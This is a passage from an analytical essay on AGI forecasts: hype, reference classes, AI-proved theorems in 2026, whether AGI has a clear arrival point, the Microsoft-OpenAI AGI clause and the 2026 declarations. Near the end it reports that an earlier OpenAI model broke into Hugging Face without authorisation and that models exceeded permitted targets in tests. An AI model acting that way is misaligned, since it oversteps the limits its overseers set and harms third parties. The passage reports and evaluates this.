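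But this is one anonymous remark, and the dates company heads give in public mostly don't follow the rule. In September 2024 Altman spoke of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. Hassabis spoke of 2030 in June 2025. Amodei came closest to the rule in October 2024, when he said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

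These dates appear in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), a theoretical paper based on statements and documents from leading figures in the field. Ordinary hype gathers around a new product or breakthrough and soon fades. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so attention and investment can continue for much longer. Because the promise is vague, investors with quite different hopes can back the same project, and a company can change its promise without admitting that it failed.

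Belsunces Gonçalves counts nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The rest concern its consequences, from the economy to human survival. A lot of money is at stake. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, then the largest funding round for any private technology start-up. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI, under which it should generate at least $100 billion in profits.

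The account is convincing about undated promises but less so about dates, which Belsunces Gonçalves thinks often shift with funding cycles and competition. The passage on dates lists what various people said and when, but doesn't compare their statements with funding rounds. A proper test would check whether company heads bring their dates forward just before they raise money. The list also mixes milestones, since Altman was talking about superintelligence and Hassabis about AGI.

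The oldest date on the list even counts a little against the theory. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He was running a young start-up, so he had a financial motive, but a date seventeen years away would have done little to hurry investors.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) studies how company heads write about AGI, with little attention to when they expect it. Barkett compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines how a text's wording and omissions support somebody's authority.

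Barkett found four moves in both essays. Each writer disclaims the role of prophet and then adopts it. Each presents AGI as the next stage of history rather than the result of choices, as when Altman reduces decades of rival research programmes and investment to "deep learning worked". Both acknowledge risks but remain just as optimistic. Both describe a future that depends on companies like theirs, yet say hardly anything about those companies as businesses.

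The disclaimer is clear in Amodei's essay, where he complains about prophets and then predicts doubled lifespans and cures for most mental illness. In Altman's essay, Barkett finds only a sentence or two conceding that the story will not be entirely positive. Barkett anticipates the objection that any careful writer hedges before making a big claim, and replies that a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it, which Amodei's does not.

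The test is fair, but Amodei only partly passes it. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical experiments and the need for data, and Barkett credits him with a real attempt to set bounds. Amodei's main guess is that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold. But he also says he is open to a thousand years of progress happening in five to ten years, which makes it hard to see what his limits rule out.

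Barkett concludes from the similarity of two competitors' essays that the style comes at least partly from their companies' position, not only from the men's personalities. Two essays are a very small sample, and Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity. Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns who gets to define the future. Barkett is not trying to show that either man is wrong about AGI, so a critic who cites the paper as a reason to expect no AGI is misusing it.

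### Witnesses with less to gain

People who distrust one forecaster's motives can look for another forecaster. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Kokotajlo left OpenAI the following year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Neither man makes a living by selling AI, though both have reputations to protect.

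Almost all the academic experts whom technology journalists interview have some financial exposure to AI, according to deBoer. *The AGI Mythology*, by industry critics at the AI Now Institute, argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up AI development. An investor who hears that a machine could be powerful enough to end the world, for example, may decide that it is worth owning. That would be an effect of the warnings, though, and the argument from profit depends on their motive. Hinton's fears may have made Google's technology look more valuable, but that need not be why he voiced them.

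Testimony from both promoters and skeptics of AI deserves the most weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. Erdil works in the AI industry, and his median date of 2040 for fully automated AI research would not help a company that wants investors to hurry. His forecast therefore deserves more weight than the same date from someone who has built a career on doubting AI.

### The argument from failed prophecies

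1. People have often predicted that a godlike power would soon arrive and save or destroy humanity.
2. All of these predictions have failed.
3. The AGI forecast is another prediction of the same kind.
4. Therefore it will probably fail.

The argument from past failed predictions does not depend on anyone's motives, and if it works, it makes AGI unlikely. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 dates on which people expected the world to end. deBoer adds cases in which people acted on such predictions. In one, a Xhosa girl in southern Africa told her community that slaughtering its cattle would bring rebirth and drive out the British. The community killed its cattle, which caused a famine.

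The predictions of human extinction in this record were bound to be failures, because nobody would be left to compile it if one had come true. This doesn't explain the failed predictions of paradise, since people would have been around to record a success.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the AGI forecast is the same kind of prediction as a religious prophecy. Defenders of the forecast prefer other reference classes, the sets of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is. They compare it with a physicist's warning in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming, or a doctor's warning about a new virus in January 2020. Some also cite the Spanish landing in Mexico in 1519, arguing that the Aztec priests' many earlier false predictions were no reason to ignore the ships.

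These cases show that enormous changes sometimes arrive quickly, but nearly all of them are disasters. It is very hard to think of a case in which people did the right things before a deadline and were rewarded with heaven on earth. The historical record therefore counts more heavily against the hopeful version of the AGI story than against the bare claim that something huge is about to happen.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) uses one reference class from biology to estimate what share of species die out when a much more capable species appears. The evidence includes the large animals that went extinct soon after humans reached their habitats. Freitas Groff combines the estimates from several classes with a weighted geometric mean, choosing the weights partly by intuition. Because a single zero would make the combined estimate zero, Freitas Groff replaces any zero with the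 next most extreme value. The exercise estimates what superhuman AI might do in its first fifty years, not when somebody will build it.

Single cases are worse evidence than any of these classes. Arguing that AI will be fine because coffee turned out to be fine is obviously hopeless, but people often make the same argument with overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee. Such cases show only that some alarms are false, which everyone already knew. Tobacco and leaded petrol harmed a great many people before governments took them seriously. To get a probability from such stories, somebody would have to count the false alarms and the neglected dangers fairly, which may not be possible.

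Defenders of the forecast make the same mistake when they cite Ernest Rutherford. In 1933 the physicist dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that eminent people can be wrong about what is impossible, but it gives no reason to think that AGI is close.

deBoer has a better comparison in the Human Genome Project, which involved real scientists, large budgets and a definite technical goal. Some people expected it to transform medicine and even to end death, and he calls its consequences underwhelming. Yet the scientists did sequence the genome, and they finished ahead of schedule. It was the transformation that failed to turn up. If AGI follows that pattern, companies will build it more or less on time and far less will change than they promised, so the case is better evidence against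 the claim of total change than against the date.

### How much the starting point matters

deBoer and Alexander have also fought over the reference class in numbers. Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, quotes deBoer's calculation and answers it. deBoer supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years in all. A life of 100 years covers about 0.03% of that (he wrote 0.33%, apparently a slip), so it would be a strange coincidence if the most important period in history fell within it.

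Alexander replies that the right number depends on how a type of event is distributed. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, so deBoer's method is correct for them. Great playwrights are spread across all the people who have ever lived, about 7% of whom are alive today. He argues that inventions are spread over technological and economic progress, most of which is recent. He measures progress on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling of output counts the same whenever it happens, and guesses that 15% of it has occurred within deBoer's lifetime.

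He then uses the economist Robin Hanson's definition of the singularity, an economic change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubles 15% to get roughly a 30% chance of another in a lifetime.

The 30% estimate is uncertain because it rests on two events, both of which took generations, and on a rough measure of progress. It also covers a whole lifetime. If it is spread evenly over eighty years, the chance for any particular four years is less than 2%, so even Alexander's generous starting point doesn't make AGI by 2030 likely. A forecaster who names a near date has to base it on evidence about AI.

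Alexander himself makes this point with an example about birthplaces. The chance that a random person was born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should stop relying on that figure.

Odds make it easy to work out how far evidence should move a belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a claim about AI a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. They then observe something 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 50 gives 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or about 34%. A claim most people would ignore has become one a government should plan for, although it is still more likely false than true.

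The same evidence leads to very different places from the starting points that deBoer and Alexander defend.

| Starting probability | Where it comes from | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | deBoer's share of calendar time | About 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | The invented example | About 34% |
| 3 in 10 | Alexander's share of progress | About 96% |

The choice of reference class can decide the argument as long as the evidence is moderate, but it matters less as evidence builds up. A second observation of the same strength would take the person in the example from 34% to about 96%, but only if it was independent of the first and not another report of the same event.

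### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

In October 2025 Heaven wrote that a smarter-than-human machine able to do everything was a dream "unmoored from reality". The next year, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's eighty-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science about which problems are hard. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved,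 also with AI.

The debunking arguments largely don't apply to these results. OpenAI gains from announcing a proof, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Even a sceptic who assumes the worst about the motives of everyone at both companies has to accept the theorem. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI released its refutation of the hypothesis with a version that a computer can check line by line, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

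They are also hard to reconcile with some of the direct arguments against AI. deBoer held that language models do not reason, and cited a chess game that ChatGPT had lost to a 1978 games console. Even if people still refuse to call what the models do reasoning, it no longer follows that the models can't come up with new and correct ideas.

Companies choose which results to announce, so the failures matter too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. One in eleven is a very high rate for open problems, but because one model produced all 372 successes,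 they count as far fewer than 372 independent pieces of evidence.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check which. Most work isn't like that. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners objected that even in mathematics, solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

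Heaven is still right that nobody has a machine that can do everything. But the phrase "unmoored from reality" no longer fits well, because in one field a machine can now outdo the best human minds at something they care about deeply, which was the most ambitious part of the dream.

The results should greatly change the mind of anyone who thought in 2025 that AI could only rearrange its training data, but they help much less in predicting when full automation will arrive. AI solving famous problems in 2026 is about as likely under a forecast of full automation in 2028 as under Erdil's median forecast of 2040, so it favours neither. To choose between them, forecasters would need to know how quickly skill at mathematics carries over to work that no computer can check, and how much it speeds up AI research.

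## Whether AGI can be a single point of arrival

The deadline framing needs a moment or threshold at which AGI begins to exist. If AI instead overtakes people at one task after another, a forecaster's date marks only one point in a long process.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in May 2025, that AGI has no point of arrival. OpenAI had recently released o3, a model that could search the web and run code while it worked on a problem. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if people know AGI when they see it, he had seen it, while others thought the improvement was marginal at best. Narayanan and Kapoor found this disagreement revealing, because a milestone as momentous as AGI should be obvious once reached.

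They also predicted that if a company declared it had built AGI, by whatever definition, the declaration would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. Two of the most powerful people in the industry made such declarations in 2026, so there is now some evidence about whether the prediction was right.

### The contrast with the atomic bomb

People often compare the race to AGI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the bomb was a real milestone, because its explosion made the project's success obvious to everyone and its effects were immediate. It helped to end the Second World War within weeks and permanently changed relations between states. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither an obvious moment of success nor an immediate effect.

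They illustrate this with an imaginary successor to o3 that has the same design but is far more competent. It always finds the right web page, and it can download and run any program it needs. Language models play mediocre chess, but this system would beat every human by downloading a chess engine. It would plausibly satisfy some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it, and it would probably fail badly at many real tasks. Two people could agree on exactly what this system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

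The example shows only that the threshold would be hard to see, not that it doesn't exist. A virus can become able to spread between people weeks before any doctor notices, and the delay doesn't make the change less important. Their argument therefore depends mostly on their other claim, that AGI would have no immediate effect.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the diffusion of electricity, computing and the internet took decades. Somebody has to turn a technology into useful products, companies have to train people and reorganise work around it, and governments have to settle the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course, however quickly the models improve.

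Even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this measure, with annual growth averaging less than 3%. The period was remarkable because growth continued for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that steam power alone was not enough to start an industrial revolution, since the Roman Empire had it and did not industrialize. They do not rule out that AI could eventually raise growth to something like 10% a year, but they think the slowest sectors would hold back the rest.

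The slowest part of a process limits how much AI can speed up the whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a drug takes ten years, five for laboratory work and five for trials in patients. An AI that does the laboratory work instantly cuts the total to five years. A far more intelligent AI saves no more time unless it can also shorten the trials.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to jobs and to international rivalry. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people move to tasks it cannot yet do, so the tasks that count as "most economically valuable work" keep changing. And if the effects of AI take decades to arrive, a country gains little by building a given system a few months before its rivals. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones, and thought the more important American advantages were cloud computing and a workforce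 better prepared to use AI.

### Capability and power

Many people who fear AGI expect a point beyond which humans can no longer stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this confuses capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, with power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Unlike capability, power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do.

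Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Amodei's description of "powerful AI". It begins with capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, then adds ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people, all of which a system can do only if somebody lets it. They conclude that no level of capability by itself takes control away from humans. They expect companies to have strong business reasons to keep AI under supervision, and want regulators to add to those reasons where necessary.

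The distinction is useful, but it assumes that a system has only the power people chose to give it. A system that is good enough at hacking can gain access that nobody granted. So for at least one skill, more capability can directly mean more power, and whether it does in practice depends on how well people secure their computers and train their models.

### Three ways to define AGI

A forecaster could still set a date for AGI if there were a testable definition that picked out something important. Narayanan and Kapoor sort existing definitions by whether they concern a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in controlled tests, and argue that each type has a fatal flaw.

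OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by impact, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition comes closest to what most people care about, but it describes the state of the world as much as the AI. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test of the AI can determine. People would find out that a system met the definition only after the long process of diffusion, too late for a warning to be useful.

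Researchers who define AGI by internal workings want to know whether a system really understands causes, makes plans and learns skills as people do. These properties are very hard to observe. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, was meant to avoid this problem by judging behaviour, but developers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without humanlike workings. AI is also jagged: superhuman at some things and worse than a small child at others. It could therefore change a great deal long before it resembled a person overall.

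Most definitions of AGI are based on behaviour, usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Benchmarks suit forecasters because the date a system reaches a given score is clear. But once a score matters, developers work to raise it, and it becomes a worse guide to whether the system is useful for anything else.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show both the attraction and the flaw of treating AGI as a single point of arrival. The series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began, consists of puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. On the launch page, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said that Astra had in effect reached human level on that benchmark, but did not say that it had done so in general. Chollet's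 own test for AGI is stricter, because it requires that nobody can still invent tasks that are easy for people and impossible for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of these definitions provides a usable signal that AGI has arrived, but "fatal" is a little strong for the flaws in behavioural definitions. Exam questions are a poor sample of work. A test that used real assignments, marked by experienced staff, would be slower and more expensive, but much harder for a system to pass without being useful.

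### AGI as a goal for research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that people disagree about AGI largely because they want different things from AI, so better tests would not be enough to resolve the disagreement. It describes six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes these traps worse.

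The trap most relevant to the arrival point is the illusion of consensus, in which people seem to be working towards the same thing because they all use the same word. A related trap is to treat the goal as purely technical, even though any definition includes judgements about which abilities are worth having. If AGI means doing economically valuable work, for instance, then caring for a relative without pay doesn't count towards it.

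Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticize "generality debt", by which they mean relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. They list eight things researchers mean by generality, including handling many kinds of task, coping with data unlike the training data, and being trainable for any task at all. A system could improve on one of these without improving on the others.

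The remaining traps concern how researchers work. Vague goals let them read almost any result as progress towards AGI. Money or luck can make a goal popular without good reasons. And people with relevant knowledge, from psychologists to the communities that will live with the technology, have little say in what companies build. The paper recommends setting more goals, making them more specific, and involving a wider group of people in choosing them.

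One reply is that researchers should improve the definition of AGI instead of abandoning the goal. In 2023 Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI, similar to the official levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that levels avoid some of the traps, and they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids them all. They still prefer to drop AGI as a goal, because its main attraction is that it gives the field a single unifying goal and because the term carries too much hype for careful researchers to control. Morris and colleagues also in effect concede that AGI is not a single point of arrival, since they replace one threshold with several.

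But a concept can be vague and value-laden and still mark a large difference. No fact about a child settles the exact day they become an adult, and societies set different legal ages, yet adults and toddlers are very different. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give good reasons to think that the exact position of the AGI line is partly a matter of choice. They do not show that crossing it will be a slow or minor change. That depends on how fast AI can improve and how quickly people adopt it.

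### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, disputes both points. Its 2025 paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view.

In that essay, Narayanan and Kapoor drew on about fifty applications that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, used in hospitals to detect sepsis, missed two thirds of cases in practice. They inferred that concern for safety makes organisations adopt AI very slowly where mistakes are serious.

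The AI Futures Project replies that this evidence covers only the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool while its doctors ask a chatbot questions on their own initiative. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees in a survey used AI at least several times a week. AI is easier to fit into existing work than any earlier technology because people can talk to it much as they would to an assistant.

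Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned such figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get an entire tariff policy from a single session. That is fair, but counting users has a similar weakness. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan counts as a user, even though the hospital's waiting list and number of beds stay the same.

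The more important part of the reply is that the decisive users in *AI 2027* are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and the armed forces. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to use its own models for research, and its staff are better at using them than anyone else. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities can rise enormously inside a few companies before most of the economy has changed at all. The resulting systems might then help remove the obstacles elsewhere. In 2025 the group expected this process to begin within two to ten years.

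The two sides also disagree about natural limits. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn from crashes, and they expect similar delays wherever learning requires experiments on people. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and concludes that the delay comes from the amount of data current systems need, which could fall. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has spent about sixteen years learning to see and move before the first lesson, but it shows that driving can be learned without twenty years of driving data.

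Narayanan and Kapoor made the bolder prediction that AI would never do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that humans are already near the limit of what is possible at both tasks. Their opponents answer that human forecasters have improved several times since the 1980s, through better selection and better methods, and that at each stage somebody could have mistaken the best performance so far for the limit.

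They also answer the charge that superintelligence is too vague to discuss. A joke paper from 2017 applied the standard arguments against superintelligence to size, and concluded that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, even though size has many dimensions and it is unclear whether a long, thin snake is. Similarly, people might argue for years about whether a borderline system was AGI but have no doubt about its successor.

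None of this is a defence of a single arrival point, and the AI Futures Project doesn't offer one. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that automation of AI research would increase gradually, without one discontinuous moment. The project replied, "We agree; there are no discontinuities in our model." It compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but which nobody would want to ski down. Both sides therefore expect AI to improve continuously, but they disagree about how fast the improvement will get.

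### Automated research as a threshold of its own

Some people who have given up on AGI as a threshold think automated AI research is a better one. They argue that advances in AI research can speed up further research, and that such a process can have a real tipping point even if all its inputs change smoothly.

Suppose that an improvement in AI makes AI research more productive, and that this leads to a further improvement r times as large as the one before. The total gain, counting the original improvement as 1, is 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. If r is less than 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − r). With r at 0.5 the feedback doubles the original gain, and with r at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. If r reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else runs out, such as chips or electricity. (This is a simplified model, and in reality r would change as the easy improvements ran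 out.)

Something like this happened when physicists built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers, each much like the last, until the pile was large enough for the chain reaction to sustain itself. The reactor is therefore a better model for the AI 2027 view than the bomb is, because its threshold came from feedback rather than from a new ingredient.

However, this threshold is a poor match for AGI. An AI could push r past 1 by excelling at AI research, even if it were hopeless at nursing or plumbing. It could also match people at most kinds of work and leave r well below 1, if experiments needed more computing hardware than anyone could supply. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this mismatch. They want early warning systems for self-improvement, and observe that definitions of AGI would not provide them. They doubt that runaway self-improvement will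 happen, because of the cost of computing, the need for some real-world data, and researchers' tendency to crowd around fashionable ideas, but they allow that they could be wrong and that the result might include "some discontinuities in impact".

The crossing also wouldn't necessarily feel like a single moment. In the simple model, progress is already ten times faster when r is 0.9 than it would be with no feedback, and a hundred times faster at 0.99, so the world might change dramatically before r reached 1. People would also have to estimate r indirectly, from how fast AI was improving after allowing for the extra hardware and staff that companies keep adding.

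Altman has moved towards this kind of goal. In October 2025 he described AGI as "this process over a number of years that we're in the middle of", according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. He thought it more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and to define what that means, than to find a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. The new goal is at least narrower, and outsiders could look for its effects in the pace of research.

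### A contract that depended on AGI

At the time, Altman's business partner, Microsoft, needed a definition of AGI, because its contract with OpenAI, first signed in 2019, let it license only the technology that OpenAI built before AGI. A great deal of money therefore depended on whether AGI had arrived, which makes the contract an unusually serious attempt to turn the idea into a threshold.

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reported that it defines AGI in almost the same way as OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had six members, could decide when the company had attained AGI. After that decision, according to VentureBeat, Microsoft's licences would not cover the new systems.

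This left six people to judge whether a machine could outperform humans at most valuable work, which nobody can establish in a laboratory. The companies apparently wanted a firmer test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the $100 billion profit test to a further agreement from 2023, which The Information reported. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profit due to its earliest investors, roughly $100 billion.

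That number can be measured, but it has little to do with intelligence. A company that had the only such system might easily earn $100 billion from it, but if three rivals built equally good systems in the same month, competition would push prices down and perhaps none of the systems could earn that much. The same system could therefore count as AGI in one market and not in another. A less capable system could also qualify if it sold enough advertising.

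In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement again. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The companies also began to use calendar dates alongside the AGI condition, and six months later they appear to have dropped the condition altogether.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
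| Whether the licence is exclusive | Exclusive until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Payments from OpenAI to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

OpenAI (2026) did not mention AGI in its April announcement, so it never said that the AGI clause was gone. Its payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. They are probably right, because none of the published terms still depends on AGI. The companies had already agreed on 2032 the previous October, so they did not replace AGI with that date in April. In April they fixed an end date for the payments and ended exclusivity immediately.

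The contract is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people won't know when AGI has arrived. Two companies with expert staff and strong reasons to be precise tried using a board, a profit target and a panel to determine its arrival within seven years, and then settled on dates. Their difficulty suggests that AGI's arrival would be much harder to recognize than a bomb explosion.

The clause's removal is weaker evidence about whether AGI will matter, because the companies also had a commercial reason to remove it. Data Center Dynamics reported earlier talks about dropping the clause because investors might hesitate to pay for ever larger data centres if a declaration of AGI could end their rights. Investors would have that worry only if they thought a declaration was possible. The companies may have removed the clause partly because they thought somebody might soon have grounds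 to invoke it.

### The declarations of 2026

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared in March 2026 that AGI was already here, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he thought an AI could run a company worth $1 billion, though not Nvidia.

On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, an analyst asked Jensen Huang what AGI and self-improving AI would do to demand for chips. Huang answered that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", then called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He said what mattered was that AI did useful work and made a profit, and he expected more computing power to bring more profit.

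OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days later. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. On 6 September Huang congratulated the company in a post on X, writing that "AGI has arrived" and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would soon be running. Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026) gives the full text.

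Within six months, Huang announced that AGI existed, dismissed the question, and announced that AGI had arrived. Both announcements helped to sell chips, but the bigger problem is that they contradict each other, since AGI could not arrive in September if it already existed in March. His remarks are consistent only if "AGI" means roughly "AI that is impressive for its time", which can arrive every year.

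Brockman was more careful. In a remark that Gizmodo quoted from Wired, he expected people to look back in a couple of years and conclude that somebody created AGI "about this time". The critics Narayanan and Kapoor had likewise argued that people could identify AGI only in retrospect, though they were far less sure that it would transform anything.

Brockman connected the new era with AI that uses a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating ordinary software. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had released an early version of this in 2024. Astra was much better at it, succeeding 72.6% of the time on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, and taking 47% less time than OpenAI's previous model. The gains were large, but the skill had already been improving for two years, and they give no reason to single out September 2026 as the moment AGI arrived.

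The earnings call also suggests that "self-improvement" could come to be used as loosely as "AGI". Huang told the analyst that AI was already "kind of recursive", because agents update their written notes after each task and do better next time. That is useful, but an agent that keeps better notes has not discovered a better way to build AI. Anyone who treats recursive self-improvement as the real threshold will need to measure whether AI research is speeding up, or executives will be able to claim this threshold has been reached, too, whenever it suits them.

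### What followed the declarations

Under the October 2025 agreement, the expert panel would have had to rule on a formal declaration of AGI by Brockman, with Microsoft's exclusive rights and share of revenue at stake. By September 2026, nothing in the published terms depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so Brockman could say he believed it had without any contractual effect.

Astra's test results did not settle the matter either. TechSpot noted that it scored nearly perfectly on several benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Claude in other areas. Which model is ahead therefore depends on which skills people care about, and so does whether a model has reached AGI.

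The declarations are too recent to test the claim that AI will take decades to change the economy. Even in *AI 2027*, machines don't run most of the economy until about 2029, so neither side expected a model released in September 2026 to transform it within months. Only someone who expected AGI to have an immediate effect, as the atomic bomb did, would have predicted that.

The declarations and the contract together support the critics' doubt that AGI can have a single point of arrival. People with deep knowledge of the same systems disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, and one of them made conflicting statements. The evidence does not settle whether automated research will produce a very steep rise in the next few years. The AI Futures Project never predicted a sudden jump, so not finding one does not count against its forecast.

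A threshold for hacking ability had practical consequences at Astra's launch. OpenAI has a "critical" category for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI had slowed the release of a model in this category in August, and it blocked access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had also introduced a test after one of its earlier models broke into the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. The test measures how often a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. Times of Oman reported that the previous model did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none.

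The break-in counts against the claim that people decide how much power an AI has, because nobody had decided to give the model access to Hugging Face. The better result for Astra suggests that developers can reduce the danger, at least on the test they designed for it. Neither fact depends on whether Astra is AGI. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had made a similar point in February. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reported that he doubted AGI was the right breakthrough to watch for, because AI's abilities are so uneven, but warned that AI might already have dangerous capabilities.

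The argument from slow diffusion is also least reassuring here. A criminal with access to a model that can break into well-defended systems can use it as soon as they have a target, without the staff training and regulatory approval that a hospital needs before AI changes how it treats patients.

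## What happens when predicted dates are missed or revised

Heaven argued that the idea of AGI is flexible enough to survive any disappointment. Critics who make this charge usually have in mind religious believers who explain the failure away and preach harder when the world doesn't end on the predicted day.

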